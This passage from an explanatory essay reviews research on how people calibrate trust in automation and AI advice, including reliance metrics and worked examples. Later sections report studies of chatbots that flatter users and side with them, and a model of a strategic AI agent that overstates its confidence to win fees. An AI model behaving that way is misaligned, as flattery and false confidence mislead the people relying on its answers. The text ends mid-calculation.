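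A failure moves trust 30% of the way to 0, and a success moves it 10% of the way to 1. If the driver's trust is 0.8, one failure lowers it to 0.56. After n successes in a row following that failure, her trust is 1 − 0.44 × 0.9ⁿ, which gives 0.79 after seven and 0.81 after eight. She needs eight successful trips to regain the trust she lost.

Suppose two drivers have the same system, and each stops using it if her trust falls below 0.5. The system fails on the first trip and then works perfectly.

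| | Driver who starts at 0.8 | Driver who starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the failure | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| What she does | Keeps using the system | Switches it off |
| Trust after eight more trips | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The two drivers began with a modest difference in trust and now have a large one, although the system treated them alike. Something similar may happen outside the example. According to the National Academies, when highly reliable automation fails, people tend to split into two groups in how much they trust it, and their general disposition to trust does not explain the split well. Lee and See argued earlier that small differences in initial trust can lead one person to adopt automatic control and another to work by hand.

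The rule can also produce under-trust in someone who never stops using the system. If the system succeeds on a share r of trips, her trust settles around the level where average gains and losses are equal:

0.1r(1 − T) = 0.3(1 − r)T, so T = r / (3 − 2r)

With a system that works 90% of the time, her trust averages only 0.75. If a wrong turn hurts her more than a right one helps, she may have good reason to demand higher reliability before using the system, but not to underestimate how reliable it is.

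People's trust is less mechanical than the rule, which treats all failures alike. The operators in the dairy, for example, were more tolerant of faults they could predict.

### Why people abandon some algorithms and prefer others

Experiments on algorithmic advice seem to contradict one another. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called "algorithm aversion". Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, and could tie their pay either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how accurate they were were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though the model was more accurate than the human forecasters.

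In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's position in the charts, then received a number as advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

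The most important difference between the studies is what participants had seen. Logg and colleagues' participants had not learned whether the advice was right when they used it, so their reactions reflected what they expected of algorithms in general. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also often chose the model if they had not watched it make mistakes. The results therefore largely agree about people with no experience of the algorithm, and the aversion appears after people have seen it err.

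High expectations may explain why errors have this effect. Lee and See describe research by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to neglect the automated aids in practice. People who expect a machine to be perfect may reject it when it makes a mistake. They expect a human adviser to make mistakes, so a mistake changes their opinion of the adviser less.

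The experiments also required different decisions. Participants who tied their pay to a model gave up control over the forecasts that determined their pay, while those who received advice could use as much of it as they liked. Someone who guesses that a person weighs 70 kilograms, hears an algorithm's estimate of 80 and settles on 75 has relied considerably on the algorithm, yet she might refuse to let it make her next ten estimates on its own.

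People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with advice from other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants chose between its estimate and their own. This fits the evidence on self-confidence from the dairy and the familiar city. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well. People who know automation well may be readier to use it. Lee and See describe a comparison by Riley in which students, who were less familiar with automation than pilots, tended to have more self-confidence and were less inclined to hand tasks over to it. Expertise did not make people more open to advice in Logg and colleagues' research, however. The national security experts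 they tested gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their estimates less accurate.

### Comparing human and machine partners

Most of these studies concern tools or advisers. Other studies compare how people react to human and machine partners in the same task, including before the partner has done anything to earn trust.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game against other students and then against two large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on text to produce language. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to the target, two-thirds of the average, wins £3. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67. If nobody picks more than 67, the target cannot exceed 45. Players who continue this reasoning,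 and expect the others to do the same, pick zero. Most people stop reasoning well before they reach zero, so a player's choice depends on how far she expects her opponents to take the reasoning.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against the language models. The number who chose zero rose from three (4%) to eleven (15%). Six of the eleven said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize, although the players would share it equally if they all chose the same number, whatever it was.

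The evidence for this difference is limited. All the students played against humans first, so they may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought more about the game. Without the one session that began with the relevant game, the difference between the averages was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for the expectation of cooperation also comes from just four students.

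Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50. The students who expected them to choose zero were wrong but won anyway, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Winning alone would not have taught these students that they had misjudged the models, and they learned the models' choices only at the end of the experiment.

Being told that a teammate is an AI can change how people judge that teammate. Eleni Georganta and Anna-Sophie Ulfert had people work together online and told some of them that their teammate was an AI, although a human played the part. *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that the 494 participants in two-person teams tended to trust a human teammate more than a supposed AI. A second experiment with 318 people in three-person teams found no such difference. Because the supposed AI was always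 a human, these experiments cannot show how people would respond to a real AI teammate.

A mistake can damage trust in a human more than trust in a robot, contrary to the pattern of algorithm aversion. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had people build structures from blocks under the guidance of either a human or a humanlike robot. The partner made a mistake, then apologised, explained it and promised to do better. Participants trusted the robot less at first, but trust fell more sharply after the human's mistake, the opposite of what Guo expected. Trust then returned to its starting level for the robot but not quite for the human.

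The invented rule for the navigation system produces the same pattern without assuming that people are more lenient towards robots. Someone who starts with trust of 0.8 loses 0.24 after one failure and needs eight successes to recover. Someone who starts at 0.6 loses only 0.18 and recovers after four successes, if she keeps using the system. So Guo's participants may have forgiven the robot more easily because they had expected less of it. By the end they saw it as more benevolent than before, but the gap between their willingness to rely on it and their willingness to rely on the human had widened again. The experiment had only about 40 participants, so its results need confirmation.

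People may also delegate to humans and machines for different reasons. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues told some operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could hand a pump to an automatic controller, and others that they could hand it to another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust developed similarly in both groups and dropped quickly when the pump's performance declined.

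However, trust was more closely related to handing the pump to the automatic controller than to handing it to the supposed human. Operators were also more likely to delegate to the human if they thought others saw them as untrustworthy, but this belief had no such effect on delegating to the machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people who share work with another person also feel they share responsibility for it. An operator who hands a pump to a machine may still feel fully responsible for any failure, and so have more reason to consider whether he trusts the machine.

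## How to measure whether reliance is appropriate

To judge whether someone relied on a machine at the right moments, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone, what the machine advised, and which of them was right. The operators in Muir and Moray's simulated dairy mostly acted in line with their own ratings of how much they trusted the controllers, but that does not show whether they relied on the controllers at the right moments.

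### Why trust ratings and agreement rates fall short

A questionnaire measures trust, but not the reliability that the trust should match. If a user rates her trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7, researchers can't tell whether that is too much or too little without knowing how often the chatbot is right, and even that isn't enough, because no particular accuracy corresponds to a 5.

Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they would rely on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, and so explained only about 18% of the variation. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap in a 1994 experiment, where information about an advisory program helped people judge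 its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether people's trust was well calibrated, because people can follow bad advice as readily as good. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 199 people told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. Higher trust ratings went with following the AI more, but not with choosing better when to follow it. Participants who gave higher ratings were slightly more likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, but also slightly more likely to abandon a right answer when it was wrong.

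Researchers often measure reliance by the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), eight reported this agreement rate and eight reported how often people changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Someone who accepts every answer has an agreement rate of 100% whether the AI is right 95% of the time or 55%. The agreement rate also includes answers the person would have given without the AI, which involve no reliance.

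### Deciding before and after the advice

In most experiments on appropriate reliance, participants now answer each case twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. The first answer shows what the participant would have done alone, so researchers can attribute a change to the advice. Researchers took this method from earlier work on how people use advice from one another. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used it.

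Suppose a clerk at an insurance company has to decide whether each of 100 claims is honest or fraudulent. At first, he and the AI are both right about 58 claims. Only he is right about 12, only the AI is right about 22, and both are wrong about 8. He then sees the AI's answers and reconsiders. In the 34 cases where one of them is right and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

| Clerk's first answer | AI's advice | Clerk's final answer | Outcome | Claims |
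|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | 6 |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios from these outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the person's initial mistakes that he corrects when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of his initially right answers that he keeps when the AI is wrong.

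RAIR = correct AI reliance / cases where only the AI was right at first = 15/22 = 0.68

RSR = correct self-reliance / cases where only the person was right at first = 6/12 = 0.50

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose the better answer would score 1 on each. The clerk accepts about two-thirds of the advice that would correct him and resists half of the advice that would mislead him.

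If he never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, he finishes with 58 + 15 + 6 = 79 right answers. He would have had 70 alone, and the AI 80. He would have had 92 if he had chosen the right answer every time either of them had it. The AI has helped him, but the company would have done slightly better by using the AI's answers without him.

The ratios show why. The clerk improves on the AI when he keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and does worse than the AI when he rejects right advice. He beats the AI only if the gains exceed the losses:

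RSR × 12 > (1 − RAIR) × 22

He gains 6 correct answers and loses 7, so he finishes with one fewer than he started with. If he had resisted wrong advice in 8 of the 12 cases, he would have finished with 81 correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, and the clerk fails this test.

We can learn little from an agreement rate about whether reliance is appropriate. In the same example, the clerk's final answers match the AI's in 87 cases, the 66 where they agreed from the start and the 21 where he switched. Two other clerks could also switch 21 times and have the same 87% agreement rate, but get very different results. One who switched only where the AI was right would finish with 91 right answers. One who switched in all 12 cases where the AI was wrong, and in 9 where it was right, would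 finish with 67, fewer than he had before he saw the advice.

### How to read the two ratios

Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older way of scoring, which includes cases where the person and the AI agreed at first. It measures how often people end up with the right answer when the AI is right and when it is wrong. By this measure the clerk follows right advice in 73 of 80 cases (91%) and rejects wrong advice in only 6 of 20 (30%). He looks as if he accepts almost anything, but he already had the right answer in 58 of the 73 cases, and he had already made the same mistake himself in 8 of the 14 cases where he accepted wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical reason to separate people whom the AI misled from people who were already wrong. A doctor who finds a cancer but changes her mind because of an AI's wrong advice is in a different position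 from one who would have missed it anyway.

A single average can also rise without any improvement in judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise such an average.

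The two ratios can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR.

Neither ratio alone shows whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. If a person switches to the AI's answer at random in 30% of disagreements, his RAIR will be about 0.30 and his RSR about 0.70, which add up to 1. A sum above 1 means that a person accepts right advice more readily than wrong advice. The clerk's sum is 1.18, because he accepts 68% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong.

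This check leads to a different interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict on each review had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases where it was right (their RAIR) and 28% of cases where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two and mostly kept their first answers. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched in 39% and 31% of cases, a somewhat larger difference. The difficulty of the task may explain much of this, since people are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews.

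Even a high sum does not prove that someone can judge an AI, because people may feel less sure when they are wrong and switch more often for that reason alone. The clerk, for example, might know nothing about the AI's strengths but have a good sense of when he is guessing.

Each person's ratios also rest on few cases. Participants in the hotel experiment each judged 16 reviews, and the AI judged eight of those correctly. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so each ratio was based on roughly four reviews per person. One different decision would change a participant's ratio by about 25 percentage points. The ratios are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for judging whether a particular person relies on an AI appropriately.

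### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

Many experiments find that people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by always following the AI, which suggests under-reliance. But when researchers check the same decisions one by one, they often find that most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this contradiction by separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

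They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which he adopts the AI's answer. The clerk does so in 21 of 34, or 62%. They then compare his score with two others. The baseline is the higher of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone, which is 80 here. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the clerk's answer and the AI's for each claim.

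This ideal decision-maker sees the claim, the clerk's first answer and the AI's advice. She also knows how these relate to the truth across all such claims, for instance that the AI is usually wrong about storm damage and the clerk usually right. She does not know the truth about this particular claim. Explanations of the AI's advice would not help her, because she already uses all the information in the claim and the advice.

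The benchmark therefore depends on how much the evidence reveals. If it always showed who was right, the clerk would score 92, and her appropriate reliance level would be 22 out of 34 (65%). If it revealed nothing about which claims the AI gets wrong, she could do no better than follow the AI every time and score 80, so the appropriate level would be 100%.

Taking 92 as the benchmark, the next step is to find the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the clerk does. With 21 switches, all in cases where the AI was right, that score is 91. Guo and colleagues divide the clerk's shortfall at this point, and express each part as a share of the possible gain over the baseline:

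reliance loss = (92 − 91) / (92 − 80) = 0.08

discrimination loss = (91 − 79) / (92 − 80) = 1.00

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The clerk follows the AI about as often as he should, so nearly all of his loss comes from accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Telling him to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would help little, because he needs to learn which claims it gets wrong.

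Guo and colleagues measure losses in points, or whatever else is at stake in a decision, because some departures from the ideal reliance level barely affect the result. If the clerk and the AI were each right half the time and nothing showed which was right in a given case, the clerk would score about the same however often he followed the AI.

They applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Each question had four possible answers, and the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some saw only its advice, while others also saw explanations of its top answer, of its top two answers, or of one or two depending on its confidence. In all four groups, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve the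 results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI.

The reanalysis confirmed that participants in all four groups followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Discrimination loss was large. Participants achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over the baseline, mainly because they accepted advice on the wrong questions.

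The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain. Every LSAT question is different, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right across many identical questions. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen the results in the data. This sets the benchmark too high and counts some unavoidable errors against participants. A more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

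The benchmark can also show that an experiment had little chance of succeeding. In a study of hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The participants' failure to improve on the AI is therefore weak evidence that they relied on it badly.

### Objections to these measures

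A sensible decision can still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of theft claims and the clerk about 60%, and nothing in the files shows which claims the AI gets wrong. The clerk should follow the AI on all of them, but his RSR falls whenever the AI leads him to give up a right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this scoring "outcome-graded" and proposes a "strategy-graded" alternative, which counts reliance as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

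Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this objection. Nobody can detect random errors, they acknowledge, so a perfect score on both ratios is a theoretical goal. Luck matters less when researchers compare large groups who face the same cases. Guo and colleagues go further by building the idea of grading strategies into their benchmark, but estimating what a person could have expected takes more data and assumptions than checking answers against a key. The ratios are simpler to use, but not every accepted error is a mistake in judgement.

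Agreement also doesn't show whether a person relied on the AI. If the clerk and the AI both call a claim honest, he may have ignored the AI or been greatly reassured by it. The ratios leave out these cases, which make up 66 of his 100 claims. Some of them may matter a great deal, because he might have looked again at the eight claims they both got wrong if the AI had disagreed with him. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

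Having the clerk decide before and after seeing the advice at least shows that he had made those eight mistakes before he saw it. Researchers can also ask how confident he is each time, which may show whether the AI's agreement reassured him. Federico Cabitza and colleagues use a scheme that also classifies cases where the AI agrees with a person's first answer, including those where the person then abandons a right answer. Such classifications can't show why a person kept an answer.

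Asking people to decide before they see advice may change how they respond to it. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it, and Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Guo and colleagues found some evidence of this effect when they reanalysed predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the case and the AI's prediction together, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Results from studies that ask for two decisions may therefore not reflect how people behave with a product that shows its answer immediately. Researchers could instead estimate what each participant would have decided alone, using answers from people who worked without the AI, but they would then not observe the participant's own first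 decision.

The answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice may not be independent of the AI either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, an online study by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), 46 people used an AI to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI, trained on data with too many dengue cases, disrupted people's ability to rely on it appropriately. The researchers also noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence people's initial answers. If users absorb an AI's errors in this way, those errors will later look like the users' own mistakes.

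The stakes in most experiments are low. Participants in the hotel experiment earned 12 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed payment. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were members of the public or online workers, and about seven studies used a simulated AI. People may check advice more carefully when an error would have consequences for them. In some experiments, participants also see errors unusually often. The AI in the hotel experiment judged 86% of reviews correctly in general, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong half the time, which gave them enough errors to study.

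Researchers can still use the same measures with professionals and real systems. Members of the public are the right participants for studies of some products, such as the symptom checker that von Felten and colleagues imitated. But a ratio from a low-stakes experiment should not be taken as an estimate of how a radiologist or claims investigator behaves at work.

All of these measures work only when there is a right answer. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may get advice that nobody can judge correct or incorrect, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* identifies personal and moral questions as a case where correctness may not apply. Much of what language models produce raises a similar problem. For example, a user can accept half of a draft letter and rewrite the rest, and Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for such open-ended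 choices.

### Whether calibration is the right goal

Measures of calibration and appropriate reliance take the AI's advice as given and assess how the person responds, so if the two don't match, the person's trust has to change. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argue that this approach leaves little room for alignment in both directions, in which people and AI systems work out together what a decision is about.

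In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the AI's claim about distance was well placed, but the shortest path was not what she needed most.

Benk and Sokol say that calibration suits "small-world" problems, decision theory's term for problems whose options and possible consequences are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options or even what they want. Instead of following the AI, the hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Measuring whether she trusted the AI the right amount does not show whether she considered these alternatives. An AI may also change a user's goals during a conversation,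 which changes the standard for judging its advice.

One reply is that the score in the hiker's case was poorly chosen. Guo and colleagues' method can use any payoff, so a researcher could score safe arrival instead of a short walk, and the AI's advice would then be wrong. Benk and Sokol respond that the method works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled". Somebody would have to realise that shelter mattered before setting the score. If nobody did, a test that only lets people accept or reject advice could not reveal the omission.

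Benk and Sokol argue that calibration has limited application, not that trust is irrelevant. The ratios and the benchmark remain useful for insurance claims, hotel reviews and LSAT questions, because researchers can check the answers. For less settled problems, Benk and Sokol propose judging whether the process of deciding reflected the person's goals, but they offer no measure of this and no experiment. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success because she had reached it well. A better process would still require calibrated trust. A hiker who has worked out with the AI that shelter matters most still has to decide whether to believe what it tells her about where the trees are.

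## Features of chatbots that raise trust without raising accuracy

The way people speak gives listeners some evidence about whether to believe them. An accountant who answers a tax question promptly and without hedging has probably dealt with it before, and a doctor who remembers what a patient told her last month has probably taken an interest in the case. People can bluff, but it takes effort and many do it badly. A language model can produce fluent, confident and attentive text as easily when its answer is wrong as when it is right, so these features are weaker evidence in a chatbot's answers.

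Bayes' rule shows how much a listener should learn from such a cue:

odds that the answer is right, after the cue = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

Suppose a human adviser sounds sure on 80% of the questions he gets right and 40% of those he gets wrong. Because he is twice as likely to sound sure when he is right, a listener who gave his answer a 50% chance of being correct should raise that to 67% when he sounds sure. If a chatbot sounds sure 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, she should stay at 50%. But if she reacts to the chatbot as she would to the adviser, she will still move to 67%. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, her extra trust is unwarranted because it would be the same if the model got worse.

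Stated trust, reliance and accuracy can change separately, and few experiments measure all three.

### Confident wording and long explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared users' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to each possible answer. Chatbots do not normally display these probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most participants lacked expertise in the academic subjects.

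The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60% on the same measure, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

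Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right, perhaps partly because they expected an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions. The researchers had included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the selected questions and PaLM 2 on 50%.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations but not the answers. Some versions began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal probability. Participants were more confident in answers that were worded with more certainty. They also trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation than when it was a bare statement of about nine words, and more still when the explanation was long. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time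 with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate overall. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. These figures combine all the versions, so they show that people relied heavily on the models but not whether confident wording or length increased that reliance.

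Confident wording is useful when it tracks accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, keeping only those where the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In this subset, participants estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their final answers did not improve, probably because recognising a doubtful answer does not provide a better one. Someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert might benefit more. The result is a simulation, since no participant saw only matched explanations.

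### Conversational and human-like style

A conversational style can make a chatbot's false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the answers more credible when the style was more conversational.

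Liao and Sundar explain the effect using what they call the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and subjective judgement. Conversation weakened this assumption. Sundar adds that a chatbot's reply seems tailored because it addresses the user's particular question. A human expert's tailored reply usually shows that she has thought about the case, but a chatbot can tailor a false answer as easily as a true one.

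The researchers also gave some participants a button to check the answer against evidence. Trust fell only among those who clicked it, and a small warning icon did not lower trust. Nearly half of the participants who had the option to check used it. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so comparing them with those who did not check cannot isolate the effect of checking.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so its measures of credibility and acceptance of false claims cannot show whether conversation makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or more willing to believe both. If conversation increases belief in both, it could help people who trust an accurate chatbot too little. McVerry's article gives no effect sizes, so the practical importance of the result is unclear.

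A warm, human-like tone had less effect in one experiment from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' (2026) *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 804 participants imagined that they were in a dispute, such as a disagreement over household responsibilities, and had asked an AI about it. They read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it, in either a neutral style or a friendly one with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". The friendly style did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

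The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured moral trust with ratings of qualities such as truthfulness and goodwill. The estimates suggest that a friendly style in a chatbot raised moral trust by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the reply was critical, but not when it was approving. Perhaps people took the friendly tone as a sign that the criticism was well meant. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that style can change people's opinion of a chatbot without changing whether they accept its advice.

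### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Approval from a chatbot that would have approved almost any plan is weak evidence that the plan is good, unlike approval from a friend who would have objected to a bad one.

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Newer models may behave differently.

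In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of the chatbots approved of the user's conduct and half criticised it. After eight rounds, people who had talked to an approving chatbot rated themselves 25% higher on a scale of how right they had been. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger, at 62% and 28%, in an experiment with imagined disputes.

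In the live conversations reported in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, people trusted the approving chatbot more. Trust in its performance was 8% higher, moral trust was 9% higher, and participants were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about equally often for both chatbots, so they do not seem to have noticed that one was flattering them.

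Part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot, which was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of approval from that of condemnation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offers several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies also include a chatbot that challenges the user.

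Personal conflicts also often have no clear right answer, so the Reddit forum's verdict, which approval moved people away from in the imagined disputes, is an imperfect measure of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a task with a definite answer, in which 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Those who received random examples of the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an unmodified GPT model. The unmodified model behaved much like a chatbot instructed to confirm users' guesses.

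A chatbot that agrees with a user can keep her from discovering a mistake even when everything it tells her is true. Suppose she is trying to work out a rule, which is "even numbers", and she guesses "multiples of four". If the chatbot offers only examples that fit her guess, such as 8, 12 and 40, she grows more confident and never finds her mistake. If it offered random even numbers, about half would contradict her guess, and the chance that five in a row would all fit is only 1 in 32. Checking each example would not protect her, because the examples are correct and only the chatbot's selection of them is misleading.

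### Whether people discount advice from machines

People's scepticism towards machines, whether from algorithm aversion or the negative machine heuristic, could offset some of the trust that a chatbot gains by sounding confident or flattering users.

Cheng and colleagues' third experiment gives little reason to expect that labelling advice as AI-generated will protect people from flattery. The researchers showed 801 people the same approving or critical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, though the experiment could have missed a small difference. Flattery had more effect on participants who thought its source was objective.

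Some users learn to discount a chatbot's praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed that it would validate any position and decided its feedback was meaningless. Some then doubted work they had been proud of. Others valued the validation and credited it with improving their mental health. These accounts come from people who noticed the flattery, so they do not show how many others missed it.

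### The Confidence Game

Developers have reasons to keep features that users like. Participants in the live conversations rated the approving chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, and Cheng and colleagues warn that training on such ratings can make models more sycophantic. Overstated confidence could also benefit developers if it persuades people to use a product more. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse this incentive mathematically in *The Confidence Game*.

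A user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent, which may fail. In the version the researchers tested, a completed task is worth 1 to her and the agent's fee is 0.10. Doing the task herself earns her 0.50, after subtracting 0.50 for her effort. Delegating it earns her p − 0.10 on average, where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, so she should delegate if p is above 0.60.

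Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent knows which. It reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate. She learns whether the agent can do the task only if she delegates it.

The user does not know how able or how honest the agent is. For an able agent, 80% of tasks are easy, and for a less able one, only 20% are. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success. A strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees, which it receives even if it fails. After each round, the user updates her beliefs about the agent's ability and honesty from its report and, if she delegated the task, from the result.

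The analysis covers two rounds. In the last one a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task if that will get it hired. The user must allow for this. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, and the agent reports high confidence on all of them. Of the 50 hard ones, 25 go to a strategic agent, which reports high confidence on those too. The chance of success after a high report is then:

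(50 × 0.85 + 25 × 0.15) / 75 = 0.62

This is just enough for her to delegate. If she thought the agent had only a 30% chance of being honest, the figure would be 0.56 and she would do the task herself.

In the first round, a strategic agent with a hard task must weigh the fee it could earn now against the fee it might lose later. Let w be the weight it puts on the current round and 1 − w the weight on the next. Suppose the user will stop trusting the agent if it reports high confidence and fails, but will hire it next time if it reports low confidence now. Measured in fees, the agent can expect:

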